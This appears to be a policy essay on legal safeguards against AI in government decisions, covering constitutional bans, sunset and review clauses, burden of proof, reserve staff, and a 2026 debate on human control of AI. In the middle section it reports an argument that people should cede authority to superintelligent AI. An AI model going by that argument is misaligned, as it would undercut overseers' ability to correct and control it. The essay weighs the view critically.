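Putting a ban in the constitution protects it best. California's proposed amendment on AI in lawmaking would need two-thirds of each house and a popular vote, and only another popular vote could undo it. But a mistake in the wording would be just as hard to correct, and the California proposal depends on the vague word "replace". A constitution should therefore contain only a short statement of who decides, such as "only a judge may decide a case", and leave definitions and supporting tasks to ordinary law. Even a short clause would be a problem if its only justification were AI's error rate,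 because that rate could fall and the clause would still be hard to remove.

If a legislature does nothing, a rule with a sunset date ends, as California's temporary ban on police facial recognition did, while a rule with a review date continues. Bans that rest on lasting reasons should therefore have review dates, and approvals should have sunset dates, so that inaction leaves the stricter rule in place. Reviews take legislative time and give lobbyists regular chances to weaken a rule, but they can also make it stricter. The EU must regularly review its list of bans, and the first amendment to that list made it longer.

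Re-approval after each model change protects an approval regime in the same way, at the price of more reviewers and some delayed improvements.

A legislature can also put the burden of proof on whoever wants a ban lifted. The law might require published evidence that a system makes fewer errors than officials on the agency's own cases, without doing worse for any group. Gathering this evidence need not take years. If officials get 8% of cases wrong and the system 4%, about 550 closed cases decided by each would usually be enough to show the difference, provided that someone can establish the right answers. Checking the results for each group would take more cases. The ban must permit such tests, or nobody could meet the burden. If the system is good, every year of delay costs the agency and its claimants €11m. A later legislature could still remove the burden of proof by repealing the statute.

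The fifth device is to keep enough officials to take the work back. Suppose the agency has people decide a random fifth of its cases without AI. If the system is good, this gives up a fifth of the benefit, or €4.4m over two years. If the system is bad, comparing the two sets of decisions should reveal it quickly. Stopping it after six months instead of two years avoids €31.5m of losses. On these figures, keeping the staff pays for itself if more than about one in eight approved systems is bad. If the system were stopped, these officials couldn't handle all 100,000 cases immediately, but they could take the most urgent ones and train new colleagues.

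Staff kept in reserve are the first target of budget cuts, because they look like waste until something fails. A legislature should therefore set the minimum number of officials in law and fund them separately from the AI project. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence doesn't guarantee a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, governments that dismiss their experienced officials will have to rebuild that experience later, which will probably cost more than keeping it.

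### The argument in November 2026

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) shows he was mainly worried about AI that could build its own successors. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

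His principle has the form of a permanent ban, but the guardrails he proposed under it are closer to conditions for approval. For example, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. For state functions, the principle would need a definition of "control". Otherwise a government could say that an official who confirms 400 recommendations a day controls them.

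Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than people, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show the cars are safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued publicly for keeping people in charge.

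*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios, whose report he was disputing, stood by it. Amodei opposes letting AI govern but is more open to letting it complete single tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also said that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

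The comparison with self-driving cars works only for some public tasks. A lower crash rate is a good reason to let the car drive because everyone agrees that crashes are bad. But people disagree about how strictly the state should treat a family that reports a pay rise late, and measuring an AI's error rate can't resolve that disagreement.

Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to an agency. Deciding one housing claim looks like a task, but deciding all of them, including what the law means in cases lawmakers didn't foresee, is much closer to governing. A legislature would have to define where a task becomes governing, for instance by reserving every new interpretation of the rules for an official.

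In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, and give bans on AI legal advice as an example. On this view, a government that bans AI from some decisions should use the time to train reviewers, collect test cases and repair the service that made AI attractive. The Dutch plan suggests that such a government may have less time than they expect, because a budget can force an agency to change before it has learned how.

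They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. An auditor can check a family's benefit calculation against its rent and income, so an agency could soon seek approval to use AI for that task. Deciding whether to believe a mother who says her adult son has moved out often has no checkable answer, and better scores on checkable tasks are a poor reason to let software make that decision.
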